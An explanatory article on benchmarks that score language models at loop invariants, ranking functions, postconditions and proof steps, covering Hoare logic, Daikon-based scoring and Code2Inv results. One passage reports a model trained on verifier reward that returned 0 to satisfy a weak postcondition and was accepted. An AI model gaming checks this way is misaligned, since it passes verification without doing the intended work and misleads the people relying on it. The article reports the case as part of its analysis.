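# Benchmarks of language models on loop invariants, ranking functions, postconditions and proof steps

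## What a program proof needs, and which parts the benchmarks ask for

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what a precise statement says it should do, on every allowed input. Testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. Engineers have verified operating-system kernels, compilers, cryptographic code and the engine that decides who may access what at Amazon Web Services. The method remains rare elsewhere because it takes so much expert labour. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, reports that published projects often have proof-to-code ratios between 3:1 and 10:1.

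To prove a program correct, someone has to write a specification, which is a precise logical statement of what the program must do. Each loop needs a fact that stays true however often the loop runs, and an argument that the loop stops. A person or a tool must also find the steps of the proof. A tool called a program verifier then checks the result by trying to prove that the program meets its specification on every allowed input.

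Since 2018, researchers have built test suites that supply all but one of these ingredients and require a machine-learning system, lately a language model, to produce the missing one. Each such test is a component task. Some scores have come close to 100%, but Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) object in *VerifyThisBench* that a score such as 97.8% does not reflect a model's ability at end-to-end verification, where it must produce the specification, code and proof from a plain-language description. To judge that objection, one has to know what each ingredient contributes, which a loop with a three-line body is enough to show.

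### One loop and the rule for proving it

The loop comes from Wu, Cao and colleagues, in *LLM Meets Bounded Model Checking*. All its variables are integers.

```
assume mid > 0, lo = 0, hi = 2*mid
while mid > 0:
    lo  = lo + 1
    hi  = hi - 1
    mid = mid - 1
assert lo = hi
```

If mid starts at 3, the values of (lo, hi, mid) are (0, 6, 3), (1, 5, 2), (2, 4, 1) and (3, 3, 0) in turn, and the loop stops with lo equal to hi. The "assume" line is the precondition, which describes the allowed inputs. The "assert" line is the postcondition, which must hold when the code finishes if the precondition held at the start. Together they form the specification.

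Running the loop from 3 proves nothing about 4. Nor can a proof simply follow the code line by line, since the number of passes depends on the input. The standard way out goes back to 1969, when the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, gave a small set of rules for reasoning about program text. In today's notation {P} S {Q} means that if P holds before S starts, then Q holds when S finishes. For a loop with guard B (the condition for another pass) and body S, the rule is that {P} while B do S {Q} follows from three premises:

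- Entry: P ⇒ I
- Preservation: {I ∧ B} S {I}
- Exit: I ∧ ¬B ⇒ Q

The letter I stands for the loop invariant, a condition that is true before the loop and after every pass through it. Hoare's loop rule contained only the preservation premise, and he obtained the other two from a separate rule about logical consequence. Work on invariant benchmarks uses a single rule with all three premises. Induction on the number of passes justifies this rule.

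For the example, take I to be "hi − lo = 2·mid and mid ≥ 0".

The invariant holds when the loop starts, because lo = 0 and hi = 2·mid give hi − lo = 2·mid, and mid > 0 implies mid ≥ 0.

To show that the loop preserves I, suppose I holds and mid > 0, so another pass begins. The pass lowers hi by 1 and raises lo by 1, which reduces hi − lo by 2. It also lowers mid by 1, which reduces 2·mid by 2, so the equation still holds. Since mid was a positive integer, it was at least 1, so it is at least 0 after the subtraction.

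When the loop exits, the guard is false, so mid ≤ 0. The invariant gives mid ≥ 0, so mid = 0, hi − lo = 0, and lo = hi.

Wu and colleagues print four answers that a GPT model gave for this loop. None works, and between them they break all three conditions. "lo + mid = hi and mid ≥ 0" is false at entry, where the left side equals mid and the right side equals 2·mid. "lo + hi = 2·mid" holds at entry but fails after one pass, because lo + hi stays the same while mid falls. The equation in "lo + hi = 2·mid + lo and mid ≥ 0" simplifies to hi = 2·mid, which also fails after one pass.

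The remaining answer was "hi − lo = 2·mid", without the bound on mid. It is true throughout every run and passes entry and preservation, but it is too weak to prove that lo = hi at exit. The exit condition gives only mid ≤ 0, and the values lo = 0, mid = −1, hi = −2 satisfy both that condition and the equation, with lo and hi different. No run reaches those values, because mid starts positive and decreases by one until the loop stops at zero. But the proof may use only what the invariant states, and the equation alone does not rule out a negative mid. The bound "mid ≥ 0" alone is also true but too weak, because it does not constrain lo and hi.

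Kamath, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) report the same failure in *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification*, on a loop that increases i and j alternately, where the goal is to prove that i = j at the end. GPT-4 gave a correct range for the loop counter and a correct fact about its parity, but nothing that linked i to j. From here on, unless noted otherwise, a loop invariant must also be strong enough to prove the goal, although some writers would still call GPT-4's statements invariants.

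A loop can have many good invariants. Here, "hi − lo = 2·max(mid, 0)" also meets all three conditions, though it looks different from the invariant above. A benchmark that compared answers with a single reference text would therefore mark some correct answers wrong.

Finding an invariant is hard (no algorithm can do it for every loop), while checking a proposed one is usually quick. This gap is the basis of guess-and-check, a method in which one part proposes candidates and a sound checker accepts or rejects them. The checker is typically an SMT solver, a program such as Z3 that decides whether any values make a logical formula over numbers, arrays and similar data true. Wu and colleagues send the solver the formula

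¬(P ⇒ I) ∨ ¬(I ∧ B ∧ S ⇒ I′) ∨ ¬(I ∧ ¬B ⇒ Q)

where I′ is the invariant for the values after the pass. Any solution is a counterexample to one of the three conditions, and a system can put it into the next prompt. If the solver establishes that no solution exists, the candidate is a loop invariant in the full sense. As Kamath and colleagues stress, soundness comes from the checking alone. The guesser may be wrong nine times out of ten and the only cost is time, which is why a language model, with no guarantee attached to anything it writes, can do this job at all.

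### Why the loop ends

Without the line that lowers mid, the loop never ends, but Hoare's rule still proves lo = hi. The proof can use "mid > 0" as the invariant. It holds at entry, and every pass preserves it because the body no longer changes mid. At exit, both mid > 0 and its negation would hold, and any statement follows from that contradiction, including lo = hi.

The rule is still correct here, because {P} S {Q} guarantees Q only if S finishes. Logicians call this partial correctness, and they call it total correctness when S is also guaranteed to finish. Hoare himself pointed out that his axioms gave no basis for proving termination.

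A ranking function shows that a loop terminates. It is an expression that is bounded below and falls on every pass through the loop. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, trace the idea, which predates the rule, to a 1949 talk by Alan Turing, who proposed that the programmer name a quantity that decreases continually and vanishes when the machine stops. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, require a ranking function f to satisfy f(s) ≥ 0 and f(s) > f(s′) whenever one pass takes the program from state s to state s′.

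In the example, mid itself can serve as the ranking function. Each pass starts with mid > 0 and subtracts 1 from it. A non-negative integer cannot decrease forever, so the loop ends after exactly as many passes as the starting value of mid. The argument depends on mid being an integer, because a sequence of fractions such as 1, ½, ¼ and so on can decrease forever without going below zero.

The difference hi − lo is also a ranking function, since it falls by 2 on each pass. But the guard involves only mid, so it doesn't bound hi − lo from below. The proof first needs the invariant hi − lo = 2·mid, which together with the guard makes the difference positive at the start of each pass. A termination proof can therefore require its own invariant, and Kamath and colleagues count such supporting invariants as part of the termination task.

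### A sound proof of a poor specification

A program that replaces the whole loop with two assignments, lo = 0 and hi = 0, satisfies the postcondition lo = hi. A verifier will correctly accept it, and the proof is sound, meaning that it establishes exactly what it claims to establish. But if the person who wrote the specification wanted lo and hi to meet in the middle of the original range, lo = hi was the wrong postcondition.

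A verifier can determine whether a program meets its specification, but no solver can determine from the formulas alone whether the specification is adequate, meaning that it captures what people wanted from the program.

To fix this specification, we can call the starting value of mid m₀ and require lo = m₀ and hi = m₀ at the end. The program that sets both to zero now fails, because m₀ is positive. But the earlier invariant is too weak to prove the new postcondition, since it shows only that lo and hi are equal. The proof also needs the invariant lo + mid = m₀. This holds at entry, each pass preserves it because lo increases by as much as mid decreases, and it gives lo = m₀ once mid is zero. The better specification makes the proof harder, so a weak postcondition in a benchmark makes an invariant task easier than it looks, even when the model cannot change the program.

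Apt and Olderog also use frozen initial values to specify a program that should put the sum of x and y into z. The postcondition z = x + y is not enough on its own, because a program could satisfy it by setting all three variables to zero. Hoare had earlier proved that his example program for division ends with x = r + y·q and a remainder r smaller than the divisor y, but he called this a "necessary (but not sufficient)" condition for correctness.

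Real data also contains weak postconditions. Tan trained a language model to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and used the verifier's result as the reward. In one task, a puzzle about packing cowbells, the postcondition required only that the output be at least zero. The model wrote a program that returned 0, and the verifier accepted it.

### From annotations to a verdict

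In Dafny the example looks like this:

```
method Meet(m: int) returns (lo: int, hi: int)
  requires m > 0
  ensures lo == hi
{
  var mid := m;
  lo := 0;
  hi := 2 * mid;
  while mid > 0
    invariant hi - lo == 2 * mid && mid >= 0
    decreases mid
  {
    lo := lo + 1;
    hi := hi - 1;
    mid := mid - 1;
  }
}
```

The "requires" and "ensures" lines give the precondition and the postcondition. The "invariant" line is an annotation, which is an invariant, assertion or hint that someone writes into a program to help the verifier finish the proof. The "decreases" line gives the ranking function. None of these lines affects how the program runs.

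Dafny translates the annotated program into an intermediate language, Boogie, which generates verification conditions and passes them to a solver such as Z3 (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025, *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*). Verification conditions are logical formulas that a verifier derives from an annotated program. If they all hold, the program meets its specification.

The derivation works backwards from the condition one wants to reach. To find out what must hold before an assignment x := t, take the condition that should hold afterwards and put t in place of x. Doing this for the three assignments in the loop body, with the invariant as the target, produces the verification condition for preservation:

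(hi − lo = 2·mid ∧ mid ≥ 0 ∧ mid > 0) ⇒ ((hi − 1) − (lo + 1) = 2·(mid − 1) ∧ mid − 1 ≥ 0)

This formula contains only arithmetic, with no program code. *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) gives the general form as P ⇒ wp(s, Q), where wp(s, Q) is the weakest precondition, the least one must assume beforehand for the code s to finish in a state satisfying Q. The solver looks for values that make the formula false, and if it proves that none exist, the condition holds.

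Calculating the weakest precondition is mechanical for straight-line code. For a loop, it becomes an infinite disjunction: the loop reaches the goal after no passes, or after at most one, or after at most two, and so on. An invariant replaces this disjunction with the three finite checks, which is why the verifier needs one supplied from outside and why so many benchmarks are about invariants.

A correct program can fail the check because Z3 cannot always prove a true verification condition, as *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (2024) explains. Developers then add assertions or lemmas to guide it. *AxDafny* (2026) gives the example of a sorting routine, where the invariant might state that the part of the array already processed is in order, and an extra assertion might state that a[j] ≤ a[j+1] at a particular point. The paper separates program synthesis (writing the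 code that runs) from proof synthesis (writing the annotations that get it through the verifier). A program that passes the check may still behave incorrectly if the tools have bugs, and researchers have found soundness bugs in both Dafny's verifier and its compiler. This led Nezamabadi and colleagues to build versions of both for a subset of the language and prove those correct.

In interactive theorem provers such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, the user states a theorem, for example that a program meets its specification, and then builds the proof with commands called tactics. After each tactic, Lean displays the remaining goals and the facts available for proving them. For the preservation condition above, the facts would be hi − lo = 2·mid and mid > 0, the goal would be the equation for the new values, and a single tactic for integer arithmetic would prove the goal. When the proof is complete,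 a small program called the kernel checks it. According to *VeriBase* (2026), this approach allows specifications and proofs that automatic solvers cannot handle, but it requires more work on the proof. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) emphasises that Lean shows a language model exactly what remains to be proved, whereas an SMT solver is a black box whose failures give the model little information.

A proof step is one lemma, hint or command in a proof whose overall goal is already fixed. It can be an assertion in Dafny or a tactic in Lean. Writing assertions and writing tactics require different skills, so a model's score on one does not necessarily predict its score on the other.

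### Counting accepted answers

Language models sample their answers with some randomness, and a second try may succeed where the first one failed. Most of the suites therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is accepted. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, set out the usual way to estimate it. Draw n answers for a task, with n at least k, and count the number c that pass. Then

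pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all tasks, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k answers contains only failures. Suppose that 3 of 15 answers pass. Then pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@5 is 1 − 792/3003, or about 0.74. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ gives 0.67, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

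They also note that pass@k amounts to having an oracle that knows the tests in advance pick the best of k answers. In ordinary programming nobody has such an oracle, but for loop invariants the checker serves as one, and anyone can run it. A user can therefore achieve the pass@15 score on invariants in practice by generating fifteen answers and checking each one. This is much less clear for postconditions, since the tests used to pick the best answer may come from a correct reference program that the user does not have.

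Deng and colleagues gave each model five attempts per task and showed it the error messages from earlier attempts. Later answers depend on earlier ones, so the success rate after five rounds of repair is a different measurement from pass@5.

### The component tasks

For most ingredients of a proof, the suite fixes the goal, so a verifier or solver can check whether an answer proves it. This check is not enough for postconditions, because a verifier would accept the postcondition "true", which holds of every program. Suites for postconditions need other evidence, such as test runs and mutants (deliberately broken copies of a program that a good postcondition should reject).

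| Component task | What is given | What the model must supply | Who or what judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop invariant, as in Code2Inv and the suite of Wu and colleagues | A short C program with one loop, its precondition and its postcondition | A condition that passes entry, preservation and exit | An SMT solver |
| Loop invariants for C programs with assertions, as in Kamath and colleagues | The program and the assertions to prove | Invariants as annotations | Frama-C, a verifier for C, with SMT solvers behind it |
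| Ranking function, as in Kamath and colleagues | A C program with one loop that should end | A ranking function and any supporting invariants | Frama-C |
| Ranking function, as in Li and colleagues | A C program with four marked slots per loop | Code and assertions for the slots, which together encode the ranking function | Checks that the program is unchanged and the assertions complete, then a symbolic verifier |
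| Postcondition | A plain-language description, often with code | A postcondition | Test runs and mutants |
| Missing annotations, as in DafnyBench | A program and its specification, without the hints | Invariants, assertions and other hints | The Dafny verifier |
| Single helper assertion, as in DafnyGym | A Dafny program whose proof fails without it | The assertion | The Dafny verifier |
| Proof step in an interactive prover | A theorem, the open goals and the available facts | A tactic or lemma | The prover's kernel, once the proof is complete |

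## Scoring invariants by agreement with another tool

A benchmark can score invariants without a solver by counting how much of an existing tool's output the model reproduces. Pei, Bieber and colleagues (2023) scored a language model this way in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Program Invariants?*, comparing its answers with the output of Daikon, a tool that infers properties of a program from the values its variables take during test runs. Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *INVBENCH*, credit them with the first evaluation of language models on invariant generation.

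This line of work uses "invariant" more loosely, to mean any property that holds at some point in a program, whether or not it helps prove anything. That point is usually the entry of a method, where the property serves as a precondition, or the exit, where it serves as a postcondition.

### How Daikon makes the answer key

*The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes how Daikon finds likely invariants. Daikon first adds instructions to the program that record the values of its variables whenever a procedure starts or finishes. Someone then runs the program, normally on its test suite, and each run produces a trace of these values. An inference engine checks the traces against a fixed list of 75 kinds of property, such as that a variable is constant, that it is never zero, that it lies between two bounds, that one variable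 is a linear function of another, or that an array is sorted. In its simplest form, the engine starts by assuming that every property holds for every combination of variables, then discards those that a recorded value contradicts and reports the rest.

The method Meet from the previous section receives m and returns lo and hi. If the tests call it with m = 1, 2 and 3, the recorded values of (m, lo, hi) at exit are (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 3). The candidate "lo = 1" fails on the second call. The candidates "lo = hi" and "lo = m" hold on all three calls, and "lo = m" is the stronger postcondition that the earlier specification lacked. But "m ≤ 3" also holds on all three, only because the tests use no larger m, even though Meet works for any positive m.

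To filter out such accidents, the real tool estimates the probability that a property would hold by chance on random data, and reports the property only if that probability is below a threshold the user sets. Three calls might therefore be too few for it to report any of these properties. It also leaves out properties that follow from others on the list.

More runs also help. Hellendoorn, Polozov and colleagues (2019), in *Are My Invariants Valid?*, give the example of a method that returns the absolute value of a number. The right postcondition is that the result is at least 0. But if no test calls the method with 0, the traces also support the claim that the result is at least 1, and only a further test can rule that out.

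### An 86% match

Pei and colleagues fine-tuned a model trained on source code, using Java programs and the invariants Daikon had found in them. The fine-tuned model predicted a program's invariants from its text, without running it. The best-performing version used a scratchpad, a space for intermediate results, and predicted invariants one after another through the program so that later predictions could draw on earlier ones.

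*Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) reports 86% precision and recall for its model, measured against Daikon's output on 200 executions per program. Precision is the share of the model's predictions that appear in that output, and recall is the share of that output that the model predicted. The model beat Daikon only when Daikon used five or fewer executions.

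Daikon can score lower than the model even though the reference invariants also come from Daikon, because it sees only a few runs while the reference is based on 200. With a few runs, Daikon reports accidental properties such as "m ≤ 3", most of which disappear as the calls become more varied. Pei and colleagues conclude that the model finds invariants of a quality comparable to those from a dynamic tool with five traces.

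This 2023 result suggests that a model can infer from a program's text much of what Daikon infers by executing it, which is useful for code that is hard to run or has few tests. But the answer key is Daikon's own output from 200 executions. Daikon therefore scores 100% whatever it prints, and a model that inferred better invariants would score lower for differing from it. The 86% measures agreement with Daikon, and how closely it reflects correctness depends on how good Daikon's list is.

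Wei and colleagues, whose benchmark was later named Quokka, raise three objections to this scoring. Daikon's list may contain false statements, a correct answer may be written in a different form from Daikon's, and nobody checks whether a matching answer helps with a proof.

### False entries in the answer key

Ernst and colleagues ran Daikon on a class that implements a stack, and it falsely reported that no element on the stack is ever null. The class allows null elements, but the test suite never pushed one. If this claim is in the answer key, a model that reads the code correctly and omits it gets lower recall than one that includes it.

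How often this happens depends heavily on the program. Hellendoorn and colleagues took 35 methods from seven large C# projects and had two raters inspect each of the nearly 500 preconditions and postconditions that Daikon inferred. The raters found that 30% were valid, 40% were incorrect, and 30% had nothing to do with the method. For example, Daikon wrongly inferred that a counter must be zero before a method adds to it, because the tests happened to call that method only once per counter.

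Arvan and colleagues found an even higher error rate in six large Java projects. Their reviewers judged 50 of Daikon's invariants without knowing which tool had produced them, and classified 38 as false in general.

Older results suggest the opposite. Ernst and colleagues report that ESC/Java, a static checker for Java, could prove over 95% of the properties Daikon proposed in their experiments, and Nimmer and Ernst found in preliminary tests that the checker verified all or most of them. The choice of programs probably explains the difference. Hellendoorn and colleagues contrast the stand-alone library classes used in the classical examples with methods in large projects, where the right precondition depends on a complicated context that no test suite covers well.

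None of these percentages can be applied to Pei and colleagues' answer key, which came from different programs with 200 executions each. That number of executions is only partly reassuring, because further executions remove a false entry only if they include a new kind of input. A test suite could exercise the stack class 200,000 times without ever pushing a null.

One could try to clean the key by looking for such inputs. In *Improving Dynamic Specification Inference with LLM Generated Counterexamples*, Balestra and colleagues (2026) had language models write tests meant to refute assertions inferred by a similar tool. According to Arvan and colleagues, this removed at most 12% of the invalid assertions.

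False entries also affect training, because a model fine-tuned on Daikon's output learns the false invariants along with the true ones. The text of Meet doesn't show that the tests stopped at 3, but the model may learn that bounds of this kind are common in the answer key and start predicting them.

### Correct answers that don't match

For an integer a, the conditions a > 0 and a ≥ 1 are equivalent. Wei and colleagues point out that if Daikon prints a ≥ 1 and the model writes a > 0, a direct comparison marks the model wrong.

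Daikon removes redundant properties, which makes such mismatches more likely. For the stack class, it printed that the index of the top element is at most the array's length minus 1, and by design it omitted the equivalent statement that the index is less than the length. It also omits weaker statements, so if it reports x = 5, it does not print x ≥ 5 or "x is odd". This helps human readers, but when the output is used as an answer key, many true statements have no entry to match.

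An SMT solver could repair much of this. To compare the two conditions on a, one asks it for an integer that satisfies one and not the other:

(a > 0 ∧ a < 1) ∨ (a ≤ 0 ∧ a ≥ 1)

No such integer exists, so the conditions are equivalent over the integers, though not over the reals, where ½ satisfies only the first. The solver could also test whether the answer key as a whole implies a prediction, in which case x ≥ 5 would be accepted. This objection is the easiest of the three to meet, at least for simple arithmetic.

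The repair does not help with a true property that Daikon cannot express. Arvan and colleagues give the example of a method in Spring, a widely used Java framework, that converts an object to a requested type. If the object already fits that type, the method returns it unchanged. Their tool, Oca, which prompts a language model for candidate invariants and tests them on real executions, found this property. Daikon reported only that the method does not change one internal field. If Daikon's output were the answer key, the one informative statement about the method would count as an error.

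Invariants that Daikon's fixed set of properties cannot express are not rare. On average across 11 projects, 28% of the invariants that Oca reported called one of the project's own methods, which Daikon's invariants cannot do. Pei and colleagues' model probably lost little from this, because it was trained to stay within Daikon's vocabulary. A general model without that training would use different notation and describe properties outside Daikon's set, and it would score lower for both. Ranking models by agreement therefore favours imitating Daikon over understanding the program, and this bias grows as models improve.

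A judge that runs a verifier avoids the problem because it needs no reference text. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) had models annotate Dafny programs and accepted any version if the Dafny verifier could verify it and prove a set of test assertions. When Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded from a single prompt, its programs were on average 8.8% longer than the experts' versions. A line-by-line comparison with the experts' versions would have marked as wrong many annotations that the verifier accepted.

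### True facts that prove nothing

Wei and colleagues' third objection is that agreement with Daikon gives the same credit for any invariant on Daikon's list, whether or not it helps prove the goal. They illustrate this with two conditions on a loop that starts with x = 3 and adds 7 on every pass, where the goal is to prove that x is never 145. The condition x > 0 is always true but doesn't help, because 145 is also positive. The condition that x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 proves the goal, because 145 leaves remainder 5.

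A property can also hold in every run and still fail as a loop invariant because a pass does not preserve it. In the loop from the previous section, hi ≥ lo always holds, so the values a tool recorded at the top of the loop would never contradict it. But if lo = 0, hi = 1 and mid = 5, then hi ≥ lo holds and the guard allows another pass, after which lo is 1 and hi is 0. No run reaches the starting values, but hi ≥ lo does not rule them out, so it fails the preservation check. Matching against a list of properties that survived testing cannot detect this kind of failure.

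Averaging over properties makes agreement an even worse measure of whether a proof will succeed. If Daikon lists ten properties of a loop and the model reproduces nine, recall is 90%, but the proof fails if the missing property is the equation that links the variables to the goal. The properties that are easiest to predict, such as "never null" or "at least zero", often contribute least to the proof.

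### Where agreement is enough

Scoring by agreement still has practical advantages. It needs no target assertion, and most code has none. Ernst and colleagues note that formal specifications are rarely available because they are tedious and difficult to write. Scoring by agreement also needs no proof, which matters for large systems. *Guiding Likely Invariant Synthesis on Distributed Systems* (2025) warns that methods with deterministic guarantees may face computational difficulties when validating invariants for large or infinite-state systems. Daikon, by contrast, has processed a set of air-traffic control tools with over a million lines of code.

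Comparing two lists of invariants takes almost no time once the reference list exists, but making that list can take a lot of computation and storage. Arvan and colleagues needed 2,817 minutes and 827 GB of disk space to run Daikon on their 11 projects, and they had to use sampled traces for three of them. Avoiding such runs is one reason to want a model that predicts Daikon's output from the source code.

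For some purposes, a property that is false in general does no harm. Ernst and colleagues recommend Daikon's output as documentation and as a check on the test suite, since a developer may learn from "x > 0" that no test used zero or a negative number. The false claim about the stack was useful in the same way, because it exposed a gap in the tests. Agreement with Daikon would be a fair measure of a model meant to produce such reports.

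The case for scoring by agreement is weaker for debugging. In Arvan and colleagues' experiment, Oca's invariants exposed 9 of 25 real bugs and Daikon's exposed 4, with both tools working from the same tests. *SemLoc* (2026) used invariants to locate faulty lines in 809 programs. Daikon produced 78 invariants per program and put the faulty line first in 3.8% of the programs, while language models produced 3.4 constraints per program and put it first in 32.2%. The comparison was uneven because the language models were given the failing tests and Daikon only the passing ones. Even so, a model that matched Daikon perfectly would have scored 3.8%.

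For proofs, the remedy is to check the model's answers with a verifier, as Wei and colleagues do in their benchmark. Nobody outside the original team can do this for Pei and colleagues' 2023 result because their model is not public, which also prevented Arvan and colleagues from comparing their tool with it. It therefore remains unknown how many of the model's matching invariants were true and how many would have helped to prove anything.

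## Code2Inv: 133 short loops judged by a solver

Code2Inv, a suite that Xujie Si and colleagues published in 2018, consists of 133 small C programs, each with one loop, a precondition and a goal that must hold after the loop. A system has to supply an invariant, and an SMT solver checks whether that invariant proves the goal, so the suite needs no answer key. Code2Inv is also the name of the system that Si and colleagues trained for the task.

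The loops may contain nested if-statements but no other loops. The programs use linear arithmetic, so they never multiply two variables together. Some branches and loop conditions depend on unknown functions, so the invariant must hold whatever those functions return. Wu and colleagues trace the programs to earlier papers and to the 2017 SyGuS contest in formula synthesis.

Each program comes with a file of logical formulas that leaves a gap for the invariant. The benchmark inserts the candidate and runs Z3 on the conditions for entry, preservation and exit, so equivalent formulas get the same verdict.

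A typical loop of this size starts with t = 10 and u = 0. While t is not zero, it lowers t by 1 and raises u by 2, and the goal is to prove that u = 20 at exit. The invariant is 2t + u = 20. It holds at entry, and each pass preserves it by lowering 2t by 2 and raising u by 2. At exit t = 0, so u = 20.

### Learning from counterexamples

The original system used reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a numerical reward. *Lemur* (Wu, Barrett and Narodytska, 2024) describes the process as follows. A neural network proposes a candidate invariant for the program, a solver checks it, and the result adjusts the network before the next proposal. This repeats until the solver accepts a candidate or time runs out.

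The network would learn little from a reward that only marked guesses right or wrong, since nearly all early guesses are wrong. A candidate's reward is therefore the number of known counterexamples it handles correctly. In the loop with t and u, the guess u ≥ 0 holds on entry and each iteration preserves it, but Z3 can refute it at exit with t = 0 and u = 5. The next candidate gets a reward for excluding that state, as 2t + u = 20 does.

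Si and colleagues reported solving 92 programs with a limit of one hour each. The network made few guesses but was slow to produce them. When Ryan, Wong and colleagues (2019) reran the system in *CLN2INV*, it needed about 17 solver calls and 267 seconds per problem on average. LoopInvGen, which enumerates candidate formulas, needed 3,605 calls but only 45 seconds.

### Fitting a formula to recorded runs

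Like Daikon, Ryan and colleagues' system CLN2INV first runs the program on random inputs that satisfy the precondition and records the variables at each pass. For the loop with t and u, this gives the states (10, 0), (9, 2) and so on down to (0, 20). The system then builds templates from the program text, such as w₁t + w₂u = b, and has to find values for w₁, w₂ and b.

Neural networks learn by small adjustments, and a formula that is simply true or false gives them no slope to follow. CLN2INV therefore replaces each comparison with a smooth function whose value lies between 0 and 1. For x ≥ 0 the function is

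S(x ≥ 0) = 1 / (1 + e^(−B(x + ε)))

With B = 20 and ε = 0.2, the value is 0.98 at x = 0, 0.5 at x = −0.2 and almost zero at x = −1. "F and G" becomes the product of the two values, and "not F" becomes 1 minus the value of F. Larger B and smaller ε bring the function closer to ordinary logic. Training adjusts the weights until the whole formula is close to 1 on every recorded state. In the example, this gives weights in the ratio 2 : 1 : 20. The system then reads the formula off the trained network and checks it with Z3, a step that Daikon's method lacks.

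CLN2INV solved 124 problems, taking 1.1 seconds each on average. Ryan and colleagues said these were all the theoretically solvable problems in the suite. In the same test, LoopInvGen solved 104 and the Code2Inv system, which uses reinforcement learning, solved 90. When Ryan and colleagues switched off CLN2INV's training and left only the fixed heuristics that build the templates, it still solved 91, about as many as Code2Inv.

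The successor, G-CLN, no longer needs templates for the logical structure of an invariant. Yao, Ryan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Nonlinear Loop Invariants with Gated Continuous Logic Networks*, attach a gate to each part of a large formula, and training closes the gates of parts that fit the data badly. They also keep the weights from all becoming zero, because that would give the equation 0 = 0, which fits any data. G-CLN solved 26 of 27 harder problems with nonlinear invariants, such as a loop that computes cubes, whose invariant needs x = n³ and two other equations. It again solved 124 problems on Code2Inv.

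By 2022 the suite was no longer much of a test of learning. *Learning to Find Proofs and Theorems by Learning to Refine Search Strategies* (2022) describes a search strategy that fits on one page of pseudocode. With a standard tree-search algorithm and no learned guidance, the strategy solved every problem in a few seconds, which surprised its inventors. They counted 132 problems rather than 133.

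### Language models reach 133

In LEMUR, the system of Wu, Barrett and Narodytska, a GPT model proposes facts about the program and a conventional verifier checks them. For Code2Inv the verifier is ESBMC, which analyses C programs directly. ESBMC first tries to prove the goal without the model's help. If that fails, the model proposes a fact, and ESBMC checks whether the goal follows from it. If it does, LEMUR next tries to prove the fact itself; otherwise the model repairs the fact.

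One example loop starts with x = 0 and adds 4 on each pass, and the goal is to prove that x is never 30. If the model proposes that x is even, the proposal is true but doesn't prove the goal, since 30 is also even. The repaired proposal, that x is divisible by 4, proves it because 30 is not divisible by 4.

LEMUR solved 107 of the 133 problems within ten minutes each with GPT-4, and 103 with GPT-3.5. ESBMC alone solved 68, so GPT-4 accounts for 39 of the 107. Most of those took four or fewer proposals, though one took 177.

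In *Loop Invariant Generation*, Bharti, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used three of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Each model received the C code, a graph of the program's control flow and the file of formulas with the gap. If Z3 rejected the answer, the model received the counterexample and tried again, up to five proposals in total.

All three models solved all 133 problems. The largest, o1, solved every problem with its first proposal. The smaller o1-mini needed a second proposal for five problems, while o3-mini solved 95 at the first attempt, 28 at the second, eight at the third and two at the fourth. CLN2INV had already solved 124 in 2019, and Wu and colleagues had reported solving all 133 in 2024, in work that also enlarged the suite to 316 problems. Bharti and colleagues overlook both results and give 107 as the previous best.

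### Why the same system gets different scores

Several teams have rerun the older systems, and their results seldom agree. *On Scaling Data-Driven Loop Invariant Inference* (Bhatia, Padhi and colleagues, 2019) used 92 tasks that Si and colleagues had published for the SyGuS contest. The Code2Inv system's score was also 92, which may be a coincidence. Wu and colleagues used all 133 programs after correcting some of them.

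| System | First reported | Ryan and colleagues: 124 tasks, 1 hour | Bhatia and colleagues: 92 tasks, 30 minutes | Wu and colleagues: 133 corrected tasks, 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code2Inv | 92 of 133 | 90 | 64 | 110 |
| LoopInvGen | – | 104 | 62 | 107 |
| CLN2INV | 124 of 124 | 124 | 86 | 124 |
| G-CLN | 124 of 124 | – | – | 116 |
| ESBMC alone | 68 of 133 | – | – | 70 |
| LEMUR with GPT-4 | 107 of 133 | – | – | 81 |
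| o1 with Z3 | 133 of 133 | – | – | – |

This table leaves out two figures for the Code2Inv system. *Enchanting Program Specification Synthesis by Large Language Models using Static Analysis* (2024) lists it at 73 of 133 loops, and Faria and colleagues quote the original result as 80%, which would be about 106 loops.

The Code2Inv system's score rose from 92 to 110, although its time limit was a sixth as long. Part of the rise comes from Wu and colleagues' corrections to 15 programs that previously had no valid invariant, which can explain at most 15 of the 18 additional successes. Faster hardware and luck may account for the rest. Ryan and colleagues attribute the small drop from 92 to 90 to a different test environment or to the network's random starting values.

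Whether a training run succeeds can depend a good deal on luck. Yao and colleagues trained the older CLN model 20 times on each of two Code2Inv problems, without the automatic restarts that the full system uses. It found a solution in 55% of runs on one problem and 70% on the other.

Wu and colleagues found a bug in the published code of CLN2INV and G-CLN and reported results for the repaired version. The repair raised G-CLN's score from 184 to 219 on their enlarged set but lowered it from 123 to 116 on the original 133 programs.

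LEMUR's fall from 107 to 81 is harder to explain, because both teams allowed ten minutes. Wu and colleagues also stopped each system after 50 proposals, which would rule out the problem that had needed 177, but few problems needed anywhere near that many. ESBMC alone solved slightly more problems in the new run, 70, so the number that GPT-4 added fell from 39 to 11. LEMUR samples the model several times and tries the most frequent proposals first. Wu and colleagues report running their language models at temperature zero, which makes repeated samples nearly alike and may explain the drop, though neither paper tests this.

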